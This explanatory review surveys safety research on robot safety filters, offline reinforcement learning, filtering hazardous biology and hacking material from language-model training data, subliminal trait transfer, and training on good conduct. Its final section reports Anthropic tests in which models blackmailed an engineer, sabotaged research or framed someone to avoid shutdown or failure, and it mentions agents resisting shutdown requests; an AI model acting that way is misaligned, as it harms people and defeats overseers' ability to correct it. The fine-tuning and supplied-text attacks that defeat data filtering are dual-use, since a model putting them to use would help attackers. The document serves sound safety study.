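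### Removing a safety filter from drones

In robotics, the overseer is often a program called a safety filter, which replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, used such a filter while training simulated drones to fly a figure of eight. Their learning algorithm, PPO, stored the command it had proposed with the result of the corrected one, so unsafe commands appeared to have safe results. Some controllers also received a penalty that grew with the size of each correction. The table gives average returns out of a possible 250.

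| Weight of the penalty | With the filter | After its removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the controllers could hardly fly without the filter. A large penalty preserved the return, but every controller still broke the safety limits once the filter was removed. The path they had to follow extended slightly beyond the permitted area, which encouraged these violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on.

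Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, set out to remove the safety filter. They distinguish two reasons a policy fails without its filter: it overrates unsafe actions whose consequences the filter hid, and it has no data on near-collisions because the filter prevented them. They trained three simulated robots to cross a space with four obstacles, then tested them without the filter. They also ran the policies on teams of 16 robots without retraining.

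SAC, the standard method in the comparison, searches for the action with the highest value according to its value network, even among actions that were never executed. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns only from the executed, safe actions. For the third ingredient, which addresses the missing states, Gadipudi and colleagues constructed situations in which robots were about to collide, used the filter to compute the right response to each, and trained the policy to imitate it. The table gives the percentage of episodes, out of 300, that had a collision.

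| Training | 3 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3 | 100 |
| IQL | 8.0 | 100 |
| SAC with invented near-collisions | 0 | 13.0 |
| IQL with invented near-collisions | 0 | 7.0 |
| Invented near-collisions only | 0 | 2.0 |

Learning from the executed action removed most of the collisions in the familiar setting, which fits Leike and colleagues' results with the off switch. It did not reduce collisions in the larger team, whose crowded situations were absent from the data. Only training on the invented near-collisions helped there. Policies trained on those alone had the fewest collisions in tests with 16 robots, but they also reached fewer of their goals.

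No collisions in 300 episodes is compatible with a true rate of about 1%. For a simpler type of motion than the one in the table, Gadipudi and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of a collision at each step. The bound is proportional to $C$, the largest factor by which the deployed robots visit any region more often than it appears in the invented situations. The guarantee depends on coverage, as it does for a tabular agent, but here the designers can supply the coverage by inventing situations, provided they have a filter that gives the right action in each one. Building such a filter is realistic for robots whose physics they understand, but much less so for dangers that nobody has worked out how to describe.

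Other recent work keeps the filter permanently, so the learned policy doesn't have to be safe by itself. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints, if the same filter stays in place when the policy is used. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls using the same filter critical to its method for competitive robots, which learn tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections from the filter.

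### Larger agents

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have replicated the off-switch result in larger agents or the forgetting experiments. Gadipudi and colleagues' robot experiments come closest to testing whether agents keep avoiding danger, but the policies had stopped learning before the filter was removed, so forgetting could not occur.

Recent shutdown tests on language-model agents can show that an agent resists being stopped, but not whether past interruptions taught it to. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for example, inserts a shutdown request into the recorded course of a task, checks whether the agent complies, and examines the reasons agents give for carrying on, such as putting the task first. To test the effect of past interruptions, a developer would have to train otherwise identical agents under different rates of interruption and compare what they learned.

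## Can a deliberately skewed dataset make an agent safe?

A developer has the most control over the sampling distribution in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps and doesn't act until training ends. The agent can't cause accidents while it learns, and the developer can inspect, filter or rebalance the records before training. But the agent also can't try an action to find out whether its estimate is right.

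### How a missing action gets the highest value

Suppose the warehouse robot can drive down an aisle at speed 1, 2 or 3. Speed 1 is worth 1 and speed 2 is worth 2. At speed 3 the robot skids off a ledge, which is worth −10. The records come from careful drivers who never went faster than 2. If the estimated value is a single weight times the speed, a weight of 1 fits every record exactly but gives speed 3 a value of 3.

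Q-learning then uses that value in its targets. The step that leads into the aisle earns nothing, so at a discount of 0.9 its target is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, when it should be 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. An error about an action that nobody took has now raised the estimate for an action in the records, and further updates carry the error to earlier steps. The errors don't average out, because taking the maximum tends to select overestimates.

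An agent that learned by acting would try speed 3, fall and correct the estimate. The offline agent falls only after training, too late to correct the estimate, and more records of careful driving won't prevent the fall. This mistaken estimate is known as extrapolation error.

The usual remedy is pessimism, which means giving low values to actions that are rare or absent in the data. Some methods subtract a penalty that is larger for actions with fewer records. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a term to the training loss that pushes down suspiciously high estimates. If pessimism lowers the value of speed 3 below that of speed 2, the robot drives at speed 2 and the target returns to 1.8. This works only if the network is flexible enough. A network that multiplies the speed by a single weight can't rank speed 2 above both other speeds, however strong the penalty.

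### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

Pessimism keeps an agent close to its data, so a developer might be able to make the agent safe by choosing what the data contain. The best evidence comes from Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the true rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1, then trained agents on the altered data using five offline methods. All their experiments together included about 16,000 training runs.

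Three of the tasks use simulated robots that should run forward as fast as possible. An episode ends early if the one-legged hopper or the two-legged walker falls, but the cheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps. The table gives scores for ATAC, a method with provable pessimism. Each score is an average over ten training runs, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

| Source of the data | Score of the data | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
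|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained agent | 44.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, random actions | 1.2 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Walker, partly trained agent | 62.0 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, mixed record of training | 15.0 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Cheetah, partly trained agent and expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

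On the first dataset, the agents trained with wrong rewards scored twice as high as the data they learned from. They also stayed upright for over 997 of the 1,000 steps on average, compared with 457 in the data. The negated reward penalises both staying upright and moving forward, so the agents can't have learned to do either from the reward.

The agents learned not to fall because of where the recordings end. An episode ends when the hopper falls, and before training on the wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also deleted the step in which it fell. The data therefore contain no way to continue from a state just before a fall. A pessimistic agent avoids such states, and it can stay within the data for 1,000 steps only if it keeps hopping. Plain imitation doesn't achieve this, because it also copies the recorded actions that led to falls. An agent trained that way scored 53.3 on the same data.

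The effect also appeared in 15 tasks for a simulated robot arm, where each recording ended when the arm succeeded or after 500 steps. In the peg-insertion task, imitation succeeded 58% of the time on new goals, while ATAC with the wrong rewards succeeded 83% to 92% of the time.

### Pessimism and biased coverage

Li and colleagues prove that this result needs both a pessimistic learner and a helpful bias in the data. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the frequency of a state-action pair in the data, and let the cost $c(s,a)$ be 1 if the pair never appears and 0 if it does. A sufficiently pessimistic learner, trained on some reward $\tilde r$, approximately solves

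$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{c} \le 0$$

where $V^\pi_{\tilde r}$ and $V^\pi_c$ are the expected discounted sums of the reward and the cost. In words, the learner looks for the policy with the most reward among those that never leave the data. Nobody has to program this constraint. It follows from pessimism, which acts like a large penalty on unrecorded actions. Li and colleagues call this the survival instinct.

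The data have a positive bias if every approximate solution to this problem, for any of the wrong rewards under consideration, is also good under the true reward $r$, to within some $\epsilon$. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

$$V^{\pi^*}_{r} - V^{\hat\pi}_{r} \le \epsilon + O(\iota)$$

with high probability, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\iota$ shrinks as pessimism and the amount of data increase. The data must cover what the best policy does, but they needn't come from a good policy.

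A second bound concerns safety:

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(\text{the agent has left the data by step } t) \le \iota$$

So if the data contain only safe states and some policy can stay among them, the agent rarely reaches an unsafe state, whatever reward it trained on. But the discount makes this bound weak for long deployments. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that is certain to leave the data at step 1,000 adds only $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, to the left side of the bound.

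Li and colleagues propose using the effect on purpose, by giving the agent a rough reward and choosing the data so that an agent that stays within the data behaves well. A developer could then teach a system to avoid harm without first collecting examples of harm, such as injured patients or hateful speech. They also warn that if the data contain a social prejudice, changing the reward may not remove it.

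### Where the effect failed

On the mixed record of training, which contains many ways of staying upright, ATAC did much worse with wrong rewards than with the true one. More varied data can therefore make an agent more sensitive to a mistake in its reward. The cheetah can't fall, so its recordings never stop early, and bad running stays within the data as easily as good running. With wrong rewards, ATAC scored below the average of its cheetah data. (On data from an expert cheetah alone it still scored above 92, because there was little else to imitate.)

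CQL almost always failed on the walker with wrong rewards, but the wrong rewards may not be the cause. With the true reward, CQL scored 81.4 on data from the partly trained walker, but only 2.1 after Li and colleagues deleted the falls. The same deletion lowered implicit Q-learning's score from 78.4 to 39.3. Li and colleagues suggest that learning became less stable without the falls, because a fall ends an episode and so supplies a target that doesn't depend on another estimate. Their safety result required deleting the falls, yet the deletion ruined CQL, a widely used learner. For ATAC on the random hopper data, deleting the falls raised the true-reward score from 5.6 to 18.8, so the deletion also explains much of the apparent advantage of wrong rewards there.

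Developers of a real system would also struggle to repeat the tuning. For each dataset and each wrong reward, Li and colleagues chose the strength of pessimism by running candidate agents in the simulator and scoring them with the true reward. This restored some of the information that the wrong rewards had removed. Even so, the choice was sometimes unreliable. One method averaged 101.1 in its two tuning runs on a hopper dataset but 58.8 in the ten runs that followed.

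In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tested safety directly on 16 datasets in which simulated robots and cars incur a cost for unsafe steps. They deleted every step that had a cost and trained ordinary offline agents on the rest. An agent counted as safe if its total cost per episode was at most about 34. ATAC, one of the ordinary agents, met this limit on 9 datasets. The best specialised method for each dataset, which could also learn from the unsafe steps, met it on 7.

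This is a good result for such a simple filter, but the agents still took many unsafe steps. ATAC's lowest cost on any dataset was about 17 per episode, although its training data had no costs. On two tasks in which a car drives in circles, the cost was around 190 to 200. The theorem doesn't account for how hard it is to find a policy that stays within the data, and here the agents often didn't find one.

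The theorem also assumes that recorded next states follow the true probabilities. Deleting only the falls can break this assumption, as with Armstrong's deleted episodes. Pessimism doesn't help, because a risky action that usually goes well isn't rare in the data. The developer would have to remove every instance of the action in that state, including those that went well.

### Two networks with the same data

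Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether data that are good enough to train one network are good enough to train another. They trained pairs of double Q-learning agents on 57 Atari games. The active agent played the game and filled a replay buffer. The passive agent had the same architecture and trained on the same batches in the same order, but never chose an action during training. The networks differed only in their random starting weights.

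The active agents learned to play, and the passive ones generally did far worse. After 100 million steps, the active and passive networks preferred different actions in an average of more than 75% of the states in the data. They usually gave similar values to the actions the active agent took, but agreed less on the values of other actions. The passive agent could not try the actions it overrated, so the data might never correct its mistakes.

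The failure didn't depend on different starting weights. In another version, Ostrovski and colleagues copied a trained agent, froze the original and let it keep playing, and trained the copy on the resulting data. The copy's play quickly collapsed in all but the easiest games, even though it started with a good policy and learned from that same policy's behaviour. It also collapsed when it learned the frozen policy's values from complete returns, without bootstrapping, so the deadly triad can't be the whole explanation. The network's estimates were accurate for common actions and wrong for rare ones, and a few overrated actions were enough to take the agent into situations that its data didn't cover.

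Bootstrapping made the problem worse. When the passive network used the active network's targets, it no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but this closed only a small part of the performance gap. More random actions in the data helped, as did wider networks on small control tasks, while training longer on each batch made the passive agent worse. Training the passive agent partly on its own experience helped most. A 10% to 20% share reduced the gap substantially, and an equal mix of its own and the active agent's data removed it.

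These agents were trained without pessimism, so the results don't contradict the survival instinct. They show that the data alone don't determine how an agent behaves. A developer who successfully trains one agent on a filtered dataset can't assume that a second agent will learn the same behaviour from it, even with an identical network.

### Varied data or good data?

If networks fail on rare actions, broad data should help, but the survival instinct works best when the data are narrow. The argument for broad data is based on the concentrability coefficient, which measures how much more often some policy could visit a state and action than they appear in the data. If a policy would spend 10% of its time beside a ledge that supplies 0.1% of the data, the ratio there is 100, and if the ledge is missing from the data, the ratio is infinite. Many error bounds multiply the network's approximation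 error by a coefficient of this kind.

*The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) proves that spreading the data evenly over all states and actions minimises the worst case for one version of the coefficient. This fits Fu and colleagues' finding that broad weightings gave higher returns. But a small example shows that even full coverage may not be enough.

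In state 1, action A gives a reward of 100 and has a 1% chance of leading to state 2; otherwise the episode ends. Action B gives a reward of −10 and always leads to state 2. In state 2, A gives −35 and B gives 30, and either action ends the episode. The best choices are therefore A in state 1 and B in state 2. The learner uses a single weight $w$ for A, whose estimated value is $w$ in state 1 and $1.25w$ in state 2. It uses a separate weight for the value of B in each state. Rewards are not discounted.

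All four pairs appear in the data, and only the mix of the two A samples matters. If about half of them come from state 1, the agent chooses correctly in both states. If the share is below 48%, or between 52% and 65%, it makes one mistake. Above 65% it makes two. At 70%, the fixed point works out as follows:

- $w$ settles at 49.0, so A appears to be worth 1.25 × 49.0 = 61.3 in state 2, more than the 30 for B.
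- The target for B in state 1 becomes −10 + 61.3 = 51.3, more than the 49.0 for A.

With the true values as targets, $w$ would be 48.8 and B in state 1 would keep its correct value of 20, so the agent would be wrong only in state 2. Bootstrapping causes the additional mistake in state 1. Letting the agent collect its own data doesn't solve the problem here. With 5% random actions, its choices changed the data mix, which in turn changed its choices, and the estimates oscillated until they no longer distinguished the better action in state 1. The passive Atari agents recovered when they trained on their own experience, but this learner has too few weights to benefit from it.

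Santos and colleagues then trained networks on fixed datasets from six small tasks. The networks were large enough to represent the right values. A deep Q-network (DQN) often failed on data from a near-optimal policy, because the data contained too few other actions. Adding at least one example of every state and action improved its results substantially. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a pessimistic method, did well on the narrow data and gained little from the added examples.

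Both DQN and CQL did worse as the data moved further from what an optimal policy would produce, even when every state and action appeared at least once. In that case DQN did better than CQL, because pessimism suppressed actions that were valuable but rare. This is a safety concern if the rare action is an emergency stop, since a pessimistic agent might learn to avoid it because people rarely needed it. The data would have to include enough emergency stops, along with the dangerous situations that call for them.

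### Learning only from a safe set

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, April 2026) deliberately relies on narrow data, with the aim of letting an agent learn without ever visiting an unsafe state. It assumes that the developer has a behaviour policy whose paths stay inside a known safe set. This policy needn't be good at the task, but it must be random enough to explore the set. The developer can build it from a trusted controller or train a network to imitate a record of safe behaviour.

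Instead of the highest next value, the target uses a soft average that favours the behaviour policy's actions:

$$r + \gamma \lambda \ln \sum_{a} \tilde\pi_b(a \mid s')\, e^{Q(s',a)/\lambda}$$

The learned policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $\tilde\pi_b(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the agent closer to the behaviour policy. Here $\tilde\pi_b$ is a smoothed version of the behaviour policy that gives every action at least a small positive probability, as the formula requires, including actions that would leave the safe set.

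In the aisle example, suppose the behaviour policy drives at speeds 1 and 2 equally often, and smoothing gives speed 3 a probability of 1%. The network again overestimates the value of speed 3 as 3. With $\lambda = 1$, the learned policy chooses speed 3 about 4% of the time. If the agent samples its speed from this policy on each trip, it is more likely than not to fall within 20 trips. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the policy chooses speed 3 about 75% of the time. The method makes unsafe actions less likely, but a large enough error in the network can still make them likely.

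Lim and colleagues prove that the equation behind their target has exactly one solution. That solution assigns a value to every action in every state, including unsafe ones, and depends on what those actions lead to, which data from the safe set can't show. The proof also treats the value of each state and action separately, and they omit a proof that learning converges. They acknowledge that a policy imitated from a dataset doesn't strictly guarantee safety when it acts.

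Their tests were small. On a frozen lake with 16 squares, the method learned faster and more steadily than ordinary Q-learning did with the same safe behaviour policy. On cart-pole, it did well when the behaviour policy came from a controller. With continuous actions and a policy imitated from a dataset, it scored poorly and its value estimates became inaccurate.

Other recent methods rely on more than the choice of data. *LexiSafe* (2026) learns from recorded costs as well as rewards, and its bound on safety violations assumes that the data cover every policy under consideration. A deliberately narrow dataset wouldn't meet that assumption. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks each action of a separately trained policy at deployment. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*,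 use the dataset and knowledge of which states are safe and unsafe to restrict the actions available while the policy improves. They prove that the resulting policy is safe with high probability.

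## Does removing dangerous material from training data keep a language model safe?

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a fixed body of text. The target is the token that comes next in the text, so there is no bootstrapping and the deadly triad can't arise. This may not hold in later stages, because developers usually then train the model with reinforcement learning, and some of those methods learn values by bootstrapping.

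The mix of text still affects what the model learns, and the model still has to extrapolate where text is missing. In Armstrong's example, deleting episodes because of how they ended gave the agent a false picture of its actions. A filter for dangerous text skews what the model learns in the same way, but on purpose. Suppose that 10 of every 100 passages about growing a laboratory culture go on to give dangerous instructions, and a filter deletes nine of those ten. One of the remaining 91 passages is dangerous, so a model that matched the filtered text perfectly would give such a continuation a probability of about 1.1% instead of 10%. A lookup table would learn the same probability, but a neural network might also work out the missing instructions from other text, which a table could not do.

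### Filtering out hazardous biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing text related to biological weapons from a pretraining corpus. It measured dangerous ability indirectly, using WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless virology and genetics.

To build the filter, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model list technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents containing at least two of the terms could then go to a small classifier, which decided whether to drop them. Only about 8% of the corpus met this threshold, so checking those documents with the classifier takes little compute. For the main part of pretraining, they skipped the classifier and dropped all of them. They used the classifier in one version of a final phase on higher-quality text, where it reduced the share of documents removed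 from 9.4% to 5%. In that version, they replaced the removed documents with others the classifier had approved, to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the test questions, so they pruned the questions first. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on a version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Their general knowledge and reasoning scores did not fall.

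Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous topics, produced scores about as low as filtering did. But filtering held up better when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further, as anyone can do with an open-weight model, whose weights are public. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores. The filtered models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as existing methods applied after pretraining could withstand.

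The attack is still small in absolute terms. Its 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the pretraining text, and someone who can run 10,000 training steps can run more. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that finding suitable text may be harder than running the training. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, even though their content is fairly harmless.

The filter gave no protection when the prompt supplied the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract of a particular biology paper. Given the abstract, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. An agent with a search tool could fetch such text itself. Adding circuit breaking protected against supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood supplied text combined with fine-tuning.

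Training on false biology did not help either. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, then added the results to the final phase of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them. They suspect that text resembling biology, even when wrong, helped the models exploit patterns in the test questions.

### Filtering single tokens

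Dropping whole documents discards a lot of harmless text, and the model can still learn from anything the filter misses. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from occasional French quotations in its English training documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites this case as a reason to filter individual tokens.

They tried to remove medicine, again a stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping biology. A classifier marks medical tokens in context, so "virus" can count as medical in an article about infection but not in one about computer security. The simpler version of the method ignores errors on marked tokens during training, so the model can use them as context but never learns to predict them. A stricter version also replaces each marked token with a blank.

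Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with and without filtering medical material from the training data. They estimated how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest models, it would need about 30 times less if the filtering removed whole documents and over 7,000 times less if it removed individual tokens.

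Larger models in these experiments also trained on proportionally more text, so training compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A factor of 30 in compute therefore corresponds to a model about 5.5 times smaller, and a factor of 7,000 to one about 84 times smaller. On medical text, the 1.8-billion-parameter model performed like an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters after document filtering, and like one with about 21 million after token removal. Its scores on two medical exams were close to chance, while its biology score fell slightly.

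Both factors grew with model size, so filtering held back the larger models more. But larger models also needed less medical fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining, to catch up with an unfiltered model. RMU, a leading method for erasing knowledge from a finished model, lost its resistance to fine-tuning faster than filtering did as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU.

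### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model more than a thousand times larger, with hacking material removed from part of its training. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task.

As this later training grew, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning itself. Moonshot removed both and kept general coding tasks. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open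 weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot's test gives an agent the source code and compiled version of a program such as the Linux kernel, along with a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The agent has three attempts to make the program run code of the agent's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

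| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the later training had raised the score 57.2 points above K3's, and the cuts lowered it by only 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain. Percentage points can understate differences near 100%, so the logarithm of the odds of success may be a fairer scale. On that scale the cuts reversed about 27% of the gain, so most of it survived by either measure.

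Removing security text and security tasks did not bring the score back close to K3's, so they don't explain the whole improvement. General coding skill most likely explains the rest. Writing an exploit takes many of the same abilities as fixing a bug: reading unfamiliar code, working out how a program uses its memory, and trying again when an attempt fails. The test also includes the source code and a hint, which makes it more like the biology questions with the abstract attached than the ones without.

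Other explanations are possible. The cuts did not reach K3's original pretraining, so K3.1 Pro may still have used what K3 learned about security there, and better general training may have made that knowledge easier to apply. The cuts may also have missed some security material. To tell these explanations apart, a developer would have to pretrain a model from scratch without security text and then give it the same coding practice.

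The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests how much skill the released model retained. It compares the model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. The two performed about equally on three simulated networks, though neither completed the institute's hardest one. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach this level. Since Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's strongest model, the result is consistent with Moonshot's aim of staying behind the frontier. K3 had been much weaker. TechInformed reports that in earlier government tests, K3 failed to run its own code in any of 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average.

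### Traits that pass through a filter

A filter can remove only what it can detect, and some traits can spread through data that contain no detectable sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything besides numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student became more likely to name that animal as its favourite. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

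Cloud and colleagues support this with an argument about gradients, which the robot with three weights can illustrate. The robot's estimate for each yard is the weight for that type of yard plus a general weight. In this example, a teacher and a student both start with all their weights at 0. Training the teacher to rate wet yards as good then adds 1 to its wet weight and 1 to its general weight. Its estimate is now 2 for wet yards and 1 for dry yards.

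The student trains only on dry yards, where it has to match the teacher's estimate of 1. Its dry and general weights rise by 0.5 each. The increase in the general weight also raises its estimate for wet yards to 0.5.

In general, let $\Delta_T$ be a small change to the teacher's weights, and let the matrix $J$ give the effect of each weight on each output in the student's training data. If both models started from the same weights, their outputs on those data now differ by about $J\Delta_T$. One gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\Delta_S = \alpha J^\top J \Delta_T$, where $\alpha$ is the step size, so

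$$\Delta_T^\top \Delta_S = \alpha\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's weights therefore never move against the teacher's change. Suppose the teacher's change was a gradient step that made it better at some task. If that step and the student's own step are both small enough, the student also gets better at the task or stays the same, whatever data it trains on.

The effect depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. Suppose the student's dry weight starts at 2 instead of 0. Training then lowers its estimate for dry yards from 2 to 1 by reducing its dry and general weights by 0.5 each. The lower general weight also reduces its estimate for wet yards to −0.5, further from the teacher's.

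The argument establishes the direction of the transfer but not its size, so the effect could be too small to notice. It covers a single small training step by a student trained to match the teacher's exact outputs, whereas real students take many steps on sampled text. It also doesn't strictly apply to a teacher that gets its trait from a prompt, because that teacher's weights never changed.

Later experiments suggest that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in two small open-weight models but not in a third, Llama 3.1. It depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the correction can be. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when fine-tuning could change all the weights.

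The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In one experiment, the student was Qwen2.5-7B and the teacher had a preference for wolves. The table gives the percentage of the student's answers at rank 32 that mentioned a wolf.

| System prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with Qwen's default prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt | Tested with an empty prompt |
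|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4 | 19.9 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 95.7 | 13.0 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 18.8 | 16.0 |

Transfer was strong when training and testing used the same named system prompt, and mostly disappeared when the prompt changed. This is only partly reassuring, because developers often use LoRA and a company may well keep one system prompt for both fine-tuning and deployment. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public. A developer who trains one model on another's output should therefore filter the data and also test the teacher for unwanted traits, or choose a teacher whose base model differs from the student's.

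### Knowledge and dispositions

The evidence favours filtering for removing knowledge, but not for removing dispositions, such as a tendency to insult people or to go along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise scientific facts because they come from a small part of the corpus. They suggest that a model can learn to be abusive or compliant from almost any part of it, because neither requires precise knowledge.

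To check this, they tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. These models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones, and a prompt containing examples of bad behaviour could still make them behave badly. Maini and colleagues had already found that, after safety training, filtered models were sometimes more vulnerable to certain attacks. They suggested that a model may need some exposure to harmful behaviour before it can learn to avoid it.

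Removing knowledge doesn't have to make a model harder to control. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. On new medical questions, the model trained with token removal refused twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it didn't refuse other questions notably more often. The model trained with document filtering did much worse, and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

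Rathi and Radford think the first model only had to distinguish unfamiliar words from familiar ones. It was poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who removed several subjects would struggle to set a different rule for each. Word familiarity would not work as a cue for abuse, because the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences.

Hacking falls in between. Some of it depends on specific facts about exploits, which a filter can remove, but much of it depends on programming skill that the developer wants to keep. For dispositions, the main alternative to filtering is to add examples of good conduct. Developers who filter out hazardous knowledge still need a way to influence dispositions, because a model disposed to help an attacker can use any hazardous knowledge the attacker puts in the prompt.

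## Does training on examples of good conduct carry over to new situations?

Developers can't write an example for every situation a model will meet, so training on good conduct is useful only if the model extrapolates well from the examples it gets. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that a language model sometimes learns a broad disposition from a narrow set of examples, and sometimes learns a habit that disappears when the setting changes. They also suggest some of the reasons for the difference.

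### Advice on other people's dilemmas

In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several developers in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent reads a company's email and learns that an engineer is about to shut the agent down. It also learns that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Anthropic designed the scenarios so that a model could reach its goal only by causing harm, and the models consistently chose to cause harm rather than fail.

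In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced misbehaviour by Anthropic's Claude 4 models mainly to a gap in their safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. In an unfamiliar role, the models probably fell back on what they had learned about AIs in pretraining, partly from science fiction. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

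Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy, training on similar dilemmas. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of them, then trained on about 10,000 answers in which the model resisted the temptation. For a second version, they generated the answers with added instructions, such as to think carefully about ethics and respect human decisions, and removed those instructions before training. These answers explained the model's values more often. In a third dataset, users ask for advice about their own ethical problems and the model answers thoughtfully, but the AI never faces a dilemma itself.

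The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with better reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
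| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the test. On an automated audit that covered a wider range of misconduct, the model trained on advice had the best overall score, while training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

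A developer who trains a language model on cases like the test therefore risks losing a warning sign without fixing the problem, as with a network that has memorised its 50 replayed accidents.

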